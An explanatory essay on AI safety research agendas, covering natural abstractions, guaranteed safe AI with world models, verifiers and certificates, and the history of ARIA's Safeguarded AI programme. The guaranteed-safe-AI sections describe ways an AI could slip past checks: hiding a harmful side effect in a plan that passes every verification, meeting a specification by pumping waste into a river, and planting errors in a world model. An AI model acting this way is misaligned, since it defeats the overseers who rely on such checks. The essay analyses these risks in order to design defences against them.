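| Several key claims lack theoretical support | Basically agreed, and he admitted being "a bit overexcited" about one | The translation theorem has a proof, but the "grand theorem" is still a hope |
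| There have been no major experiments | It is hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing | The image editor and the fluid project settled nothing |

The reply about variables did not satisfy the reviewers. Wentworth argues that things mostly affect their neighbours, so it makes sense to divide the world into small local regions. But physicists often, and reasonably, describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from that centre. These variables are not local, because the centre of mass depends on every particle. Wentworth would need a principled reason to exclude such descriptions, or a proof that they lead to the same abstractions.

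Wentworth and one of the reviewers also disagreed about rigour. Wentworth said he was trying to find the right answers quickly and would leave a defensible proof until he had all the pieces. Defining terms precisely too early can commit researchers to the wrong idea. The reviewer accepted that academics often waste effort this way, but warned that people can also keep thinking about important problems without ever producing a usable result. Natural latents give Wentworth's view some support, because he waited for a better definition and found one, but the lack of applications supports the reviewer's warning.

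Nate Soares was harsher in a shorter review the same year. He liked Wentworth's intuitions and his willingness to aim at the whole alignment problem, but found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked at them closely. He did not reject the basic idea, and Wentworth liked his retelling of the gas example enough to quote it. Both reviews came out before natural latents, so we can't infer from them whether that work would have changed the reviewers' minds.

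### Too few examples

One commenter on the 2025 update accused Wentworth of jumping from a few cases to a very general theory, a mistake Francis Bacon described four centuries ago. The commenter thought the theory of natural latents lumped together things that should be kept apart, such as a particular tree and the general concept of a tree. They suggested studying particular words in detail, then groups of similar words, and generalising slowly.

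A second commenter doubted that there is a compact theory to find. They compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, to which many separate ideas contribute. They guessed that thousands of people in history had added at least as much to our understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell had. Still, the first commenter ranked Wentworth's writing on the philosophy of alignment third among everyone they had read, and the second thought he was very likely among the ten people who understood alignment best.

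Wentworth's method is a partial answer. He and Lorell test their ideas day to day on awkward cases, such as one solid object that a simulation can represent as connected particles, a grid of lit cells, or a mesh that changes over time. A good theory should find the same object in all three. They have also written small simulations of magnets and chemical reactions. Wentworth argues that these are reasonable places to look because abstractions, if they are natural, should show up in ordinary physical systems.

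That defence works for objects and materials, but an AI's goals would probably involve concepts like consent or harm, and success with solid objects gives little reason to expect the same mathematics to cover such concepts. The second commenter's objection is harder to settle, because only a finished theory could refute it and a long run of partial results would fit either view.

### Do different minds learn the same concepts?

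Wentworth's plan also depends on how much the concepts of different minds overlap, an empirical question that no theorem can settle. Lang, Jenner and Chan found the evidence mixed in 2023. Image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order, and researchers can often line up one network's internal representations with another's. But a 2014 comparison of such networks found that some features appeared in one network and not in others. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT several times and found that the copies generalised differently on later tasks.

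Shared training data could explain much of this agreement, so systems that learned separately are a better test. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, yet researchers found human chess concepts inside it. Similarly, fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have nerve cells that respond only to lines at a particular angle, although the larger arrangement of these cells differs between species.

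These examples support convergence where different minds face the same task or the same simple patterns of light. They are much weaker evidence about abstract concepts. Even shared data doesn't guarantee convergence. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, such as rotations of a shape, and found that different networks learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same data in the same sequence. Even if each network drew on a limited set of natural abstractions, an engineer would still have to find out which ones a given AI had learned.

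The overlap may also be smallest for the concepts that matter most for alignment. The commenter who cited Bacon argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds are built, so they may not be natural for an AI with a different design. An AI that learned from human writing would probably still have some concept of love, since it needs one to predict what people write, but that concept may not match ours closely enough to serve as a goal.

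A reader argued in the comments under *The Plan 2022 Update* that an AI might learn what trees are and still get important decisions wrong because of odd cases, such as whether a palm counts as a tree. Wentworth replied that a concept is a cluster of similar things and doesn't need an exact border. The reader answered that two networks with different training data would learn slightly different clusters, and that most of the danger would come from the cases where they disagree.

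## What would guaranteed safe AI guarantee, and how?

Under guaranteed safe AI, people would check what an AI proposes to do, without needing to interpret its concepts or find its goals. A gatekeeper would let an action or product through only if it came with a checked safety guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general framework, and ARIA's programme is one version of it.

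A typical guarantee would be that a plan has at most a 0.1% chance of causing a flood. The number comes from a mathematical model of the world, so it applies to the real world only if the model is accurate enough.

### The three components

The framework has three parts. The world model is an explicit mathematical description of the environment that predicts what would happen after each action the AI might take. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. The verifier tries to prove that the AI's output meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

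Suppose an AI has a plan for draining a tank of industrial waste. The tank is empty at level 0 and overflows at 100, and the level is now 80. Waste is still flowing in, so the world model predicts that each minute the level will rise by 1 with probability 0.4 or fall by 1 with probability 0.6. The job ends if the tank empties. The safety specification allows at most a 0.1% chance that the tank ever overflows.

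Without a world model, the verifier could only check rules about the AI's inputs and outputs, such as "open the valve whenever the gauge reads more than 70". It couldn't check that the tank won't overflow, because that also depends on the pipes and on how fast the waste arrives.

The AI itself can be a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues think it may often be easier to describe the world than to understand the AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They treat which is easier in a given domain as an empirical question.

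They also require a specification that an AI can satisfy completely. An AI that has to keep the risk below 0.1% can stop once the risk is that low. If it were told to make the risk as small as possible, it would always have a reason to go further, perhaps by shutting down the factory that produces the waste.

### Levels of rigour

Each component can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

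| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The opinions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by human experts | Hand-written formal rules for a few simple properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
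| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
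| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same search, starting where problems seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | A search with a known limit on what it has missed so far |
| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | A proof of such a limit that people can read and check |

The ranking leaves out difficulty. Nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification, while engineers routinely write level 3 specifications for robots and medical devices. One system can also combine several levels. Its designers might prove that a sensor works in every possible world but use a much weaker model of the people nearby.

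Dalrymple and colleagues say a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The tests and red-teaming that developers mostly use today are at lower levels.

### How a certificate works

A certificate is a mathematical object that proves a property and is much easier to check than to find. For the tank, it can be a function V that gives a number to each level and meets three conditions:

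- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 if the tank has overflowed.
- V does not rise on average from one minute to the next, whatever the current level.

The chance that the tank ever overflows is then at most the value of V at the start. To see why, let r be the chance that it has overflowed by some time, and suppose the process stops if it overflows. V is at least 1 in those cases and at least 0 in all others, so its average is at least r. That average can't exceed V's starting value, so neither can r. This holds for any time, so the same limit applies to the chance that the tank ever overflows.

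For this tank, one function that works is V(x) = 1.5^(x − 100), where x is the level. It is always positive and equals 1 when the tank overflows. A rise in the level multiplies V by 1.5 and a fall divides it by 1.5, so the average after one more minute is

0.4 × 1.5 × V(x) + 0.6 × V(x) / 1.5 = 0.6 × V(x) + 0.4 × V(x) = V(x)

The level starts at 80, where V is 1.5^(−20), or about 0.0003. The risk of an overflow is therefore at most about 0.03%, and the gatekeeper lets the plan through.

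Somebody had to think of the function, but anyone can check it with a line of arithmetic. In a more complicated system, an AI could search for V, and nobody would have to trust the AI because a wrong answer would fail the check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program for checking formal proofs can be a few hundred lines long. People would still have to trust this program, the world model and the specification.

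Weaker guarantees are also possible. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes methods whose risk estimate is certain to become correct eventually if they keep running. The estimate can still be too low when the computation stops, so it is less useful to a gatekeeper than the proof about the tank.

### What if the world model is wrong?

Suppose waste flows in faster than the engineers thought, and the level actually rises with probability 0.5. The chance of an overflow is then 80%. The proof is still valid for a tank whose level rises with probability 0.4, but it doesn't apply to the factory's tank.

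| True probability that the level rises | Chance that the tank overflows |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.03% |
| 0.45 | 1.8% |
| 0.49 | 44% |
| 0.50 | 80% |

This is the central objection in Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing or about a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

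Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. Engineers who don't know the exact probability might still be confident that it is never above 0.45. They could then use V(x) = (11/9)^(x − 100), which doesn't rise on average for any probability up to 0.45, even if the probability changes every minute. This would prove the risk is at most 1.8%. A model that allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps for some things that couldn't, is called a sound overapproximation.

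With this extra caution, the gatekeeper would block the plan, because 1.8% is above the 0.1% limit. The AI would have to find a better plan, such as opening a second valve. If the engineers could only say that the probability was at most 0.5, the best limit they could prove for the original plan would be 80%. So the range has to include the true probability but be narrow enough for some useful plan to pass. Using a range in this way is close to Kosoy's use of credal sets, and Ammann suggests infra-Bayesian probabilities as one way to represent such uncertainty.

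Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions well enough. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann again answers that a limit can be enough. If the gauge is unreliable but the tank's level is certainly no higher than 85, the original certificate's 0.23% limit on the risk still holds. But if the gauge reads 80 when the true level is 95, the risk is about 13%.

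The same approach could work for people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could list a range of things each person might do, and the plan would have to be safe whichever of them the person did. That avoids simulating a brain. But people can do so many things that a range wide enough to be safe might rule out nearly every plan, especially if some people are trying to cause an accident.

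Another proposal is for the guarantee to include the chance that the model is wrong. If a plan is proved safe for n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million and 37% if ε is one in a thousand. But engineers would still have to estimate ε, and they could be just as wrong about that as about the inflow.

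### Watching for errors

A runtime monitor is a program that compares what happens with what the world model predicted. In the tank, it could count how often the level rises. If the true probability of a rise is 0.5, it should count about 50 rises in the first 100 minutes instead of the predicted 40. That excess is two standard deviations, which is suspicious but could be luck, and the tank already has about a 5% chance of having overflowed. After 400 minutes, the excess would be about four standard deviations, which is very strong evidence of an error, but the chance of an overflow by then would be about 32%.

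A monitor is therefore most useful when errors show up well before they cause harm. The system also needs something safe to do when the monitor raises an alarm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that simply switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so they want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

Ammann describes one way to build this, the black-box simplex architecture. A capable controller normally runs the system, with a simpler one as backup. Suppose a drone's simple controller can always stop it within 10 metres. The verifier only has to prove that the drone will still have 10 metres of clear space ahead after the next couple of steps, not that the capable controller will avoid obstacles for the whole flight. If it can't prove this, the simple controller takes over.

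This is a good answer to Dickson's complaint that guarantees might only cover short periods, at least where a backup can undo the danger. It wouldn't help after a laboratory had released a virus, because no controller could bring the virus back. Risk also accumulates over a series of short guarantees, so a 0.01% risk of disaster each day becomes about 3.6% over a year.

Dalrymple and colleagues' most general defence is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world. Like Kosoy, they see an advantage in writing those assumptions down. They also argue that an AI could carry out a dangerous plan reliably only if accurate models of the relevant parts of the world were possible. This argument is less convincing, because an AI needs to understand only one weakness to exploit it, while a safety guarantee has to account for all of them. An AI's model might also be accurate but impossible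 for people to audit.

### A bet about locks

Some advocates have made much stronger claims. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) called mathematical proof the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. They proposed applying proofs to physical machines as well as software.

A public bet will test a small part of this idea. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) listed projects that could show its value, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would try to make such a lock, that the attempt would fail in design or manufacture, or that the lock would turn out to be pickable. He bet $10,000 against $1,000 from a supporter of the approach.

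Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified lock design that rules out mechanical picking and built at least three locks to that design. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one open. He wins if they succeed, and the supporter wins if they make credible attempts and fail. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the experts can study it in advance.

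A lock is a good test because it is small, but its proof still depends on a model of metal parts, friction and the tools a burglar might use. Someone could pick it by doing something the model left out. If nobody builds one in time, we would learn more about how much interest the project attracted than about whether it is possible. Success would also be limited evidence about an AI that manages a supply chain, since a lock has few moving parts and only one job.

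A correct proof applies to a real machine only if that machine matches the verified model. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the wiring of a DNA synthesiser matches its verified design and contains no secret back door. Attackers have already broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the underlying hardware. Ammann proposes using cryptography to tie a certificate to a particular system, together with hardware that reveals tampering. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes the match between the verified model and the built system in its criteria for good formal evidence. In a treaty, a certificate can help rival countries trust each other only if they can tell which machine it describes.

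### Harms that nobody specified

The specification for the tank covers only overflows. An AI could meet it by pumping the waste into a river, and the certificate would still be valid. The engineers could add a rule about the river, but the AI might then send the waste somewhere else they hadn't thought of.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which the greenhouse controller also had, and say that a specification for a capable AI may have to be very accurate. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm, but people disagree about whether some cases are harmful. Chatbots are especially difficult because whether advice is harmful can depend on who reads it and what they do next. Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots.

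Software has the same problem. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory. But proving that the program never damages another computer on the internet would require a description of every computer it might contact, including bugs nobody has found yet.

Ammann mainly replies that engineers don't have to write down everything people value. They can specify a region that is clearly safe and keep the system inside it, even if this rules out some harmless plans. Other AI systems could look for gaps by describing surprising outcomes that a draft specification would allow. For example, an AI might point out the river before anybody runs the pump. This would probably catch many mistakes, though the reviewers would still have to recognise which outcomes were harmful.

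DNA synthesis is a useful test of how far a cautious specification can go. The machines that make DNA for laboratories could also make parts of a dangerous virus. Dickson says predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating it in a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds likewise thinks a proof that DNA is safe for humans would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

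A commenter under Dickson's essay objected that he had replaced the proposal with a much harder one. Supporters want machines that can't make particular pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body. Ammann suggests checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, by modelling how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the cell's surface. If a virus had 20 proteins and human cells had 5,000 surface proteins, there would be 100,000 pairs to check. She accepts that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

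Her version is far more realistic than simulating a body, although she says it is still too hard for current methods. It also guarantees less. Some viruses need several proteins working together to enter a cell, so testing pairs separately could miss them. A sequence could also produce a poison, or a virus that kills crops, without infecting a person. Each additional danger would need its own specification and model.

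A very capable AI might also hide a harmful effect in a plan that passes every check. If 1,024 plans meet the specification, the AI's choice among them can carry ten bits of information (2^10 = 1,024). The AI might use that freedom to pick the one plan with a side effect that the world model doesn't cover. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that only one plan is acceptable, so that the AI can only give that plan or refuse. This would work for a task with one right answer, but most practical tasks have many, so engineers would have to add a rule for choosing among them or leave the AI some freedom.

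### Can proofs keep up with large systems?

One tank has 101 possible levels, but ten tanks have 101^10 combinations, or about 10^20. Checking each combination separately would take too long, so a verifier needs a formula that covers many cases at once, as V does, or a way to divide the system into parts.

If each tank has at most a 0.03% risk of overflowing, the risk that any of the ten overflows is at most 0.3%. To analyze each tank separately like this, the engineers have to show that its level rises with probability at most 0.4 whatever happens in the others. That may not be true if a pump moves waste from one tank to the next. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using software to work out how to divide up a system and what conditions each part must meet for the others to rely on. This should help most with systems whose parts affect each other in only a few ways.

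Engineers have proved important properties of real software. Ammann's examples are seL4, a small operating-system core with a full formal proof, and HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. She credits HACMS with showing that formal methods can eliminate exploitable bugs. But researchers took about 20 person-years to first verify seL4, which had fewer than 10,000 lines of code at the time. At the same rate, ten million lines would take more than 20,000 person-years.

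A verified program can also be part of a larger system with many unverified parts. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) notes that a proof shows that software meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. So even an unbreakable operating system could correctly run a harmful plan.

Neural networks are much harder to verify than ordinary programs. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters, which he considers very small, is far too large for existing tools to verify usefully. A proof would also have to cover the rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, because a proof that assumes exact arithmetic could be irrelevant.

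A common shortcut is to calculate a range for each number in the network that must contain its value, but these ranges can quickly become too wide. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a method that treats the two copies of x separately gives a range from −1 to 1. In a large network, errors like this can build up until the final range includes every possible output. Better methods keep track of how the numbers are related, but that takes more computation.

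Supporters therefore don't want to depend on proofs about large networks. A network could produce a plan, a small controller or an ordinary program, and the verifier would check only that output. Tegmark goes further in a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*. He wants to turn what a network has learned into verified code that would replace the network.

This avoids the hardest proofs, but it might give up much of what makes AI useful. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. For example, nobody has a short program that could replace a neural network at recognising a pedestrian in the rain. A car could still use a network to recognise pedestrians and a verified controller to decide how to brake, but the proof would then have to allow for the network's mistakes.

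### What AI-written proofs have changed

AI has made the proof itself much less of an obstacle. Ammann reported that success rates on miniF2F, a set of competition-style mathematics problems in formal languages, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. In July 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs in about two years. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound, which suggests that this forecast was close, at least for some problems. However, people had to check that proof by reading it, because it was not written in a formal language that a program could check.

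Software verification has progressed too. Tegmark reported a 96% success rate for verification in his talk, although that figure means little unless we know how difficult the programs were. In December, Willison (2025) highlighted Martin Kleppmann's prediction that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream programming, and pointed to a JetBrains study from earlier that year that had promising results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three verification languages. Much stronger models have appeared since.

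Verification could be especially useful for AI-written code. A proof that a certain kind of bug is absent helps only defenders, whereas an AI that is good at finding bugs can help attackers just as much. Ammann hopes that proofs that are easy to produce would let people replace vulnerable software on a large scale. This looks like the most realistic near-term benefit, because programmers can specify many security properties precisely without modelling the outside world in much detail.

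Faster proofs help less with physical systems. Suppose a project needs nine months to build a world model and write a specification, then 27 months to complete the proof. If AI made the proof instant, the project would take nine months instead of three years, but any further time savings would have to come from the modeling and specification.

Dickson thinks AI will not help greatly with the modelling until it is superintelligent, which would be too late. He argues that experts have already spent millions of hours on problems such as modelling biology, so adding more workers with human-level ability might not be enough. Ammann expects help much sooner, from AI assistants that suggest parts of a model and find its errors, much as coding assistants already help programmers. She seems likely to be right about electricity grids and supply chains, where scientists and engineers already understand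 the main processes. Dickson's argument is stronger for human biology, where much of the basic science is missing.

Ammann doesn't want AI to take over the modelling completely, because a misaligned AI could deliberately put a mistake in the world model. She wants human experts to be able to audit the whole model. An AI might write a thousand pages of equations in an hour, but the experts would still need time to read them.

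## What happened to ARIA's timetable for Safeguarded AI?

In 2022, before ARIA had a programme, Dalrymple published an early version of his plan, called the Open Agency Architecture. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled saying at the time that the work would take 5 to 10 years (finishing between 2027 and 2032). As he remembers it, the AI safety researcher Connor Leahy called the plan hopeless and said it would take 30 to 60 years (finishing between 2052 and 2082).

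The plan was a stop-gap. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, written under the name davidad, he said he would prefer AIs that people could trust as virtuous moral agents, but feared that nobody would learn how to build them before artificial general intelligence arrived. He proposed instead a strictly limited AI that could protect the world, perhaps for some decades, while researchers worked on the deeper problem. He thought the solution would probably include something like Kosoy's physicalism, so he was in effect trying to give agendas like hers more time.

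He based the plan on four hypotheses:

- People can build a world model that is accurate enough for the job and still understand it.
- They can list features of the future such that humanity is probably safe if all of them stay near zero.
- Software can verify trained AIs against the model, soon enough for developers to gain by switching to this method.
- Designers can limit how far ahead an AI plans, so that it doesn't fix the future permanently.

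He was pretty confident about the last and considered the others plausible. If one was false, he expected to find out before deployment, which would make the plan "a flop rather than a catastrophe". The third hypothesis included a deadline from the start, because a method that arrived after developers had built dangerous AI would be no use to them.

### The original design

ARIA's £59m programme began in mid-2024. Dalrymple divided it into three parts and gave each one an objection to answer.

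| Part | Objection | Planned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can formally specify what makes a system safe in the real world | Software that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write world models and specifications, and that checks proofs |
| Machine learning | Training an AI that provably meets a specification would cost too much to be competitive | A trained controller for an important complex system, tested in simulation, with verified limits on risk and better performance than uncertified controllers |
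| Applications | Nobody would use such an AI | An organisation that runs one in everyday production |

The applications part would provide the promised demonstration in at least one narrow domain. Dalrymple wanted domains that scientists already understood in principle, where the main difficulty was the number of interacting parts.

ARIA planned to spend £18m, about 30% of the budget, on the machine-learning part. Dalrymple's call for proposals in June 2025 offered the full amount to a single British non-profit, which would have to raise at least £3.6m elsewhere and keep its work secure. He wanted the security because a method for making AI reliably meet its specification also works when the specification is harmful.

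### Why the length of the route matters

Dalrymple also wanted to change what rival developers and governments believed. In 2024 he thought they saw the safe route as 30 years of research that would yield about 3% of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime. He hoped a successful programme would persuade them that it was 13 years and 6%, and he projected that the actual time would then be 10 years. These were his own estimates for a simple game-theory model.

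In a stripped-down version of that game, two players each choose between the safe route and a race. Winning the race with an aligned AI is worth 1 and an accident is worth 0. Racing has a 50% chance of an accident, which Dalrymple's appendix treats as the least confident assumption. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the safe route has no accidents and that the loser of a race gets nothing. The first player's expected payoffs are then roughly these, where α is the value of the safe route:

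| | Rival takes the safe route | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe route | α | 0 |
| Race | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If α is below 0.25, both players prefer a race to joint caution, and the game is a deadlock. Between 0.25 and 0.5, it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from joint caution but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Above 0.5, it is a stag hunt, in which each player does best to be cautious if the other is cautious and to race if the other races, so they still need some way to trust each other.

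The value of α depends on how long the players have to wait for the full benefits of AI. Dalrymple discounted future value by 5.33% a year, the US interest rate when he wrote. If the route takes T years and yields a share α₀ of unconstrained AI's value during that time, then

α = γ^T + α₀ × (1 − γ^T), where γ = 1/1.0533

The term γ^T is the share of all discounted value that comes after year T. For his projected reality, Dalrymple used 10 years and 16.9% in the appendix, and the formula gives his result of about 66%. His chart has 20% instead of 16.9%.

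| Estimate | Years | Value along the way | α | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 0.23 | Deadlock |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 0.54 | Stag hunt |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 0.66 | Stag hunt |

The length of the route affects α much more than the value it yields along the way. If the 30-year route yielded 20% instead of 3%, α would rise only from 0.23 to 0.37. Cutting the route to 10 years with the yield still at 3% would raise α to 0.61. With a 5% yield, α falls below 0.5 if the route takes more than a little over 14 years, close to the 15-year limit in Dalrymple's thesis.

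The result also depends on how patient the players are. At a discount rate of 1%, even the 30-year route with a 3% yield has an α of about 0.75, which is enough for a stag hunt. A government that cared a lot about future generations might therefore accept a much longer route than an investor would.

Perceived danger matters just as much. If the players put the chance of an accident at 10% instead of 50%, racing against a cautious rival is worth 0.9, and an α of 0.66 is no longer enough. In Dalrymple's own sensitivity analysis, the game is likewise a prisoner's dilemma when accident risk is low and a stag hunt when it is higher. A programme could therefore meet its research targets and still fail to produce cooperation because people had become less worried about AI.

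### How ARIA changed the programme

ARIA cancelled the £18m machine-learning award in November 2025, after applications had closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities he had wanted to pay for would "come online soon by default". When he mentioned he would probably choose none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and he quickly agreed.

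The decision was reasonable for some of the planned work. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models better at writing code and proofs, and a small public programme would have had trouble keeping up. The machine-learning team would also have trained special-purpose controllers that a verifier could certify, each with a backup controller to take over when verification failed. It is less clear that AI companies will build such controllers by default, because their main products are general-purpose models.

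Then, for a different reason, ARIA dropped the second phase of the applications work, which would have funded physical systems such as power grids. ARIA had wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper with far less risk than through a general chatbot. That plan assumed that developers might not release the most dangerous AI openly, and ARIA said this had turned out to be false. A gatekeeper gives much less protection if people can get an equally dangerous model without one.

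Dalrymple stepped down as programme director and became a technical adviser. His successor was Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began and had answered many of the criticisms of guaranteed safe AI. In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis for the programme. She moved the £18m into tooling and made cybersecurity the first application. Her reasons were that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

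The programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software, designs and models much faster than people can. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first example was a verified firewall for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control. It would protect connections between parts of that infrastructure that now run over the public internet. He preferred software partly because it gives results faster than physical systems do.

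Power grids and supply chains are still possible applications, but Ammann treats them as something to attempt as the tools mature. She defines success within the programme's lifetime as "credible proof points" on important systems, together with the toolkit behind them. A verified firewall could meet that definition without showing that a certified AI can run a grid better than the people and software that run it now, as the original demonstration required.

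Her thesis also relies on AI being somewhat trustworthy, whereas Dalrymple first planned to get useful work out of AIs that nobody trusted. Ammann still wants proofs to remove the need for blind trust, but she says that how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is. She lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

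### What ARIA has delivered

The June 2025 call included dates for the whole programme, so we can compare them with what happened.

| Milestone | Date set in 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning team approves the requirements for the software | May 2026 | ARIA never appointed the team |
| Choice of 2 to 4 application areas for full products | July 2026 | ARIA dropped this phase and chose cybersecurity |
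| Full specification of the modelling and proof language | September 2026 | Dalrymple said a theory document would come out that month |
| Finished software tools | August or September 2027 | Early code exists |
| Deployable products or pilot deployments | End of 2027 | ARIA now plans demonstrations in cybersecurity |

Most of the output so far is theory. Scientists use separate mathematical languages for electrical networks, epidemics, computer programs and other systems, and the programme's theorists want a common framework in which models of all of these can work together. A lockdown, for example, changes the demand for electricity, so a planner may need to connect a model of an epidemic to a model of the grid. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that a document hundreds of pages long would set out this theory. Its publication is a milestone that outsiders can easily check, but they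 would need much longer to judge whether the framework works.

The main software he described is Kolm, which is partly a database and partly a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. Kolm is meant to check proofs step by step while many contributors, whom he expects to be mostly AIs, are still building them. He also wants it to accept results already checked in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. Programmers had only begun to write the code when he gave the interview.

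Checking each addition separately could save a lot of work. If a project has 100,000 proved results and an AI adds one more, the database checks only the new proof. People still have to audit the specifications, so Ammann has also funded work on how a small human team could review what many AI agents produce.

On the applications side, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. It is now developing tools with industrial partners. This work is useful preparation, but it is not yet the demonstration that Dalrymple promised.

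The 2026 cybersecurity call had two tracks, one for teams that would build and verify important software and another for a team that would attack it. The call closed on 1 July, and ARIA said it would announce the winners "in the coming months". It has since opened a rolling call for more builders, who will work in eight-week cycles, and a central team will attack their software. A group that started in January 2027 would have time for about six cycles before the programme ends that December.

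### On schedule, but for what?

Dalrymple says the technical work is on track to produce some useful tools by the end of 2027. This seems plausible for the theory and the software, and ARIA's full funding of the tooling work helps. But he is judging a programme he designed and still advises. His claim also can't cover the whole original programme, because ARIA cancelled one of its three parts and replaced much of another. We therefore can't learn much from its record about whether 5 to 10 years was a good estimate for the Open Agency Architecture. Nobody has yet tried to complete the hardest steps, such as building a world model that covers the main ways an AI could cause a catastrophe.

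He also says the work will come too late for its first purpose, which was to stop developers from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence. Developers would have needed the method by now for that to work. The researchers' dates moved very little, but the deadline moved earlier.

His third claim is political. From 2022 to 2025, he assumed that researchers would develop a safe method and that governments would then require everyone with enough computing power to use it. He now considers an agreement to slow frontier AI development infeasible. He cites a late-2025 Reuters report on a Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips. He argues that even if the project fails, China's leaders have enough reason to expect success that they see a slowdown as a bad deal.

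He also thinks cooperation has become less attractive because current alignment methods are working fairly well. If leaders trust their own AI more than they trust a rival to keep its promises, they will prefer to race. Lower perceived danger has the same effect in his 2024 game. He said coordination would be easy if everyone believed the chance of catastrophe was 50% or more.

This argument is about what governments believe, so it could go out of date quickly. Dalrymple says a big enough warning, such as an AI suddenly turning out to be misaligned, could still lead to a shutdown, although he thinks this is unlikely. He also considers a narrower deal feasible, in which the United States and China could keep racing but would put their most capable models behind filters that block dangerous uses, instead of releasing them for anyone to download.

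### Dalrymple's lower estimate of doom

Dalrymple now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe for humanity below 5%. According to the podcast's introduction, which an AI model wrote, his figure in 2022 was in the seventies. He expects some rogue AIs but also many aligned ones, which could join forces against the rogue ones. The programme's tools would help the aligned AIs prove to each other that their work is sound, which gives much of the same research a new purpose.

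His optimism comes largely from his own conversations with AI models. For years he has tested new models to see whether they were becoming wise, and in 2025 he began to think that some were. He connects this with the philosophical view that some moral claims are true and that a capable mind can come to recognize them. But he describes his evidence as "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer the evidence", so his confidence alone gives other people little reason to adopt his number.

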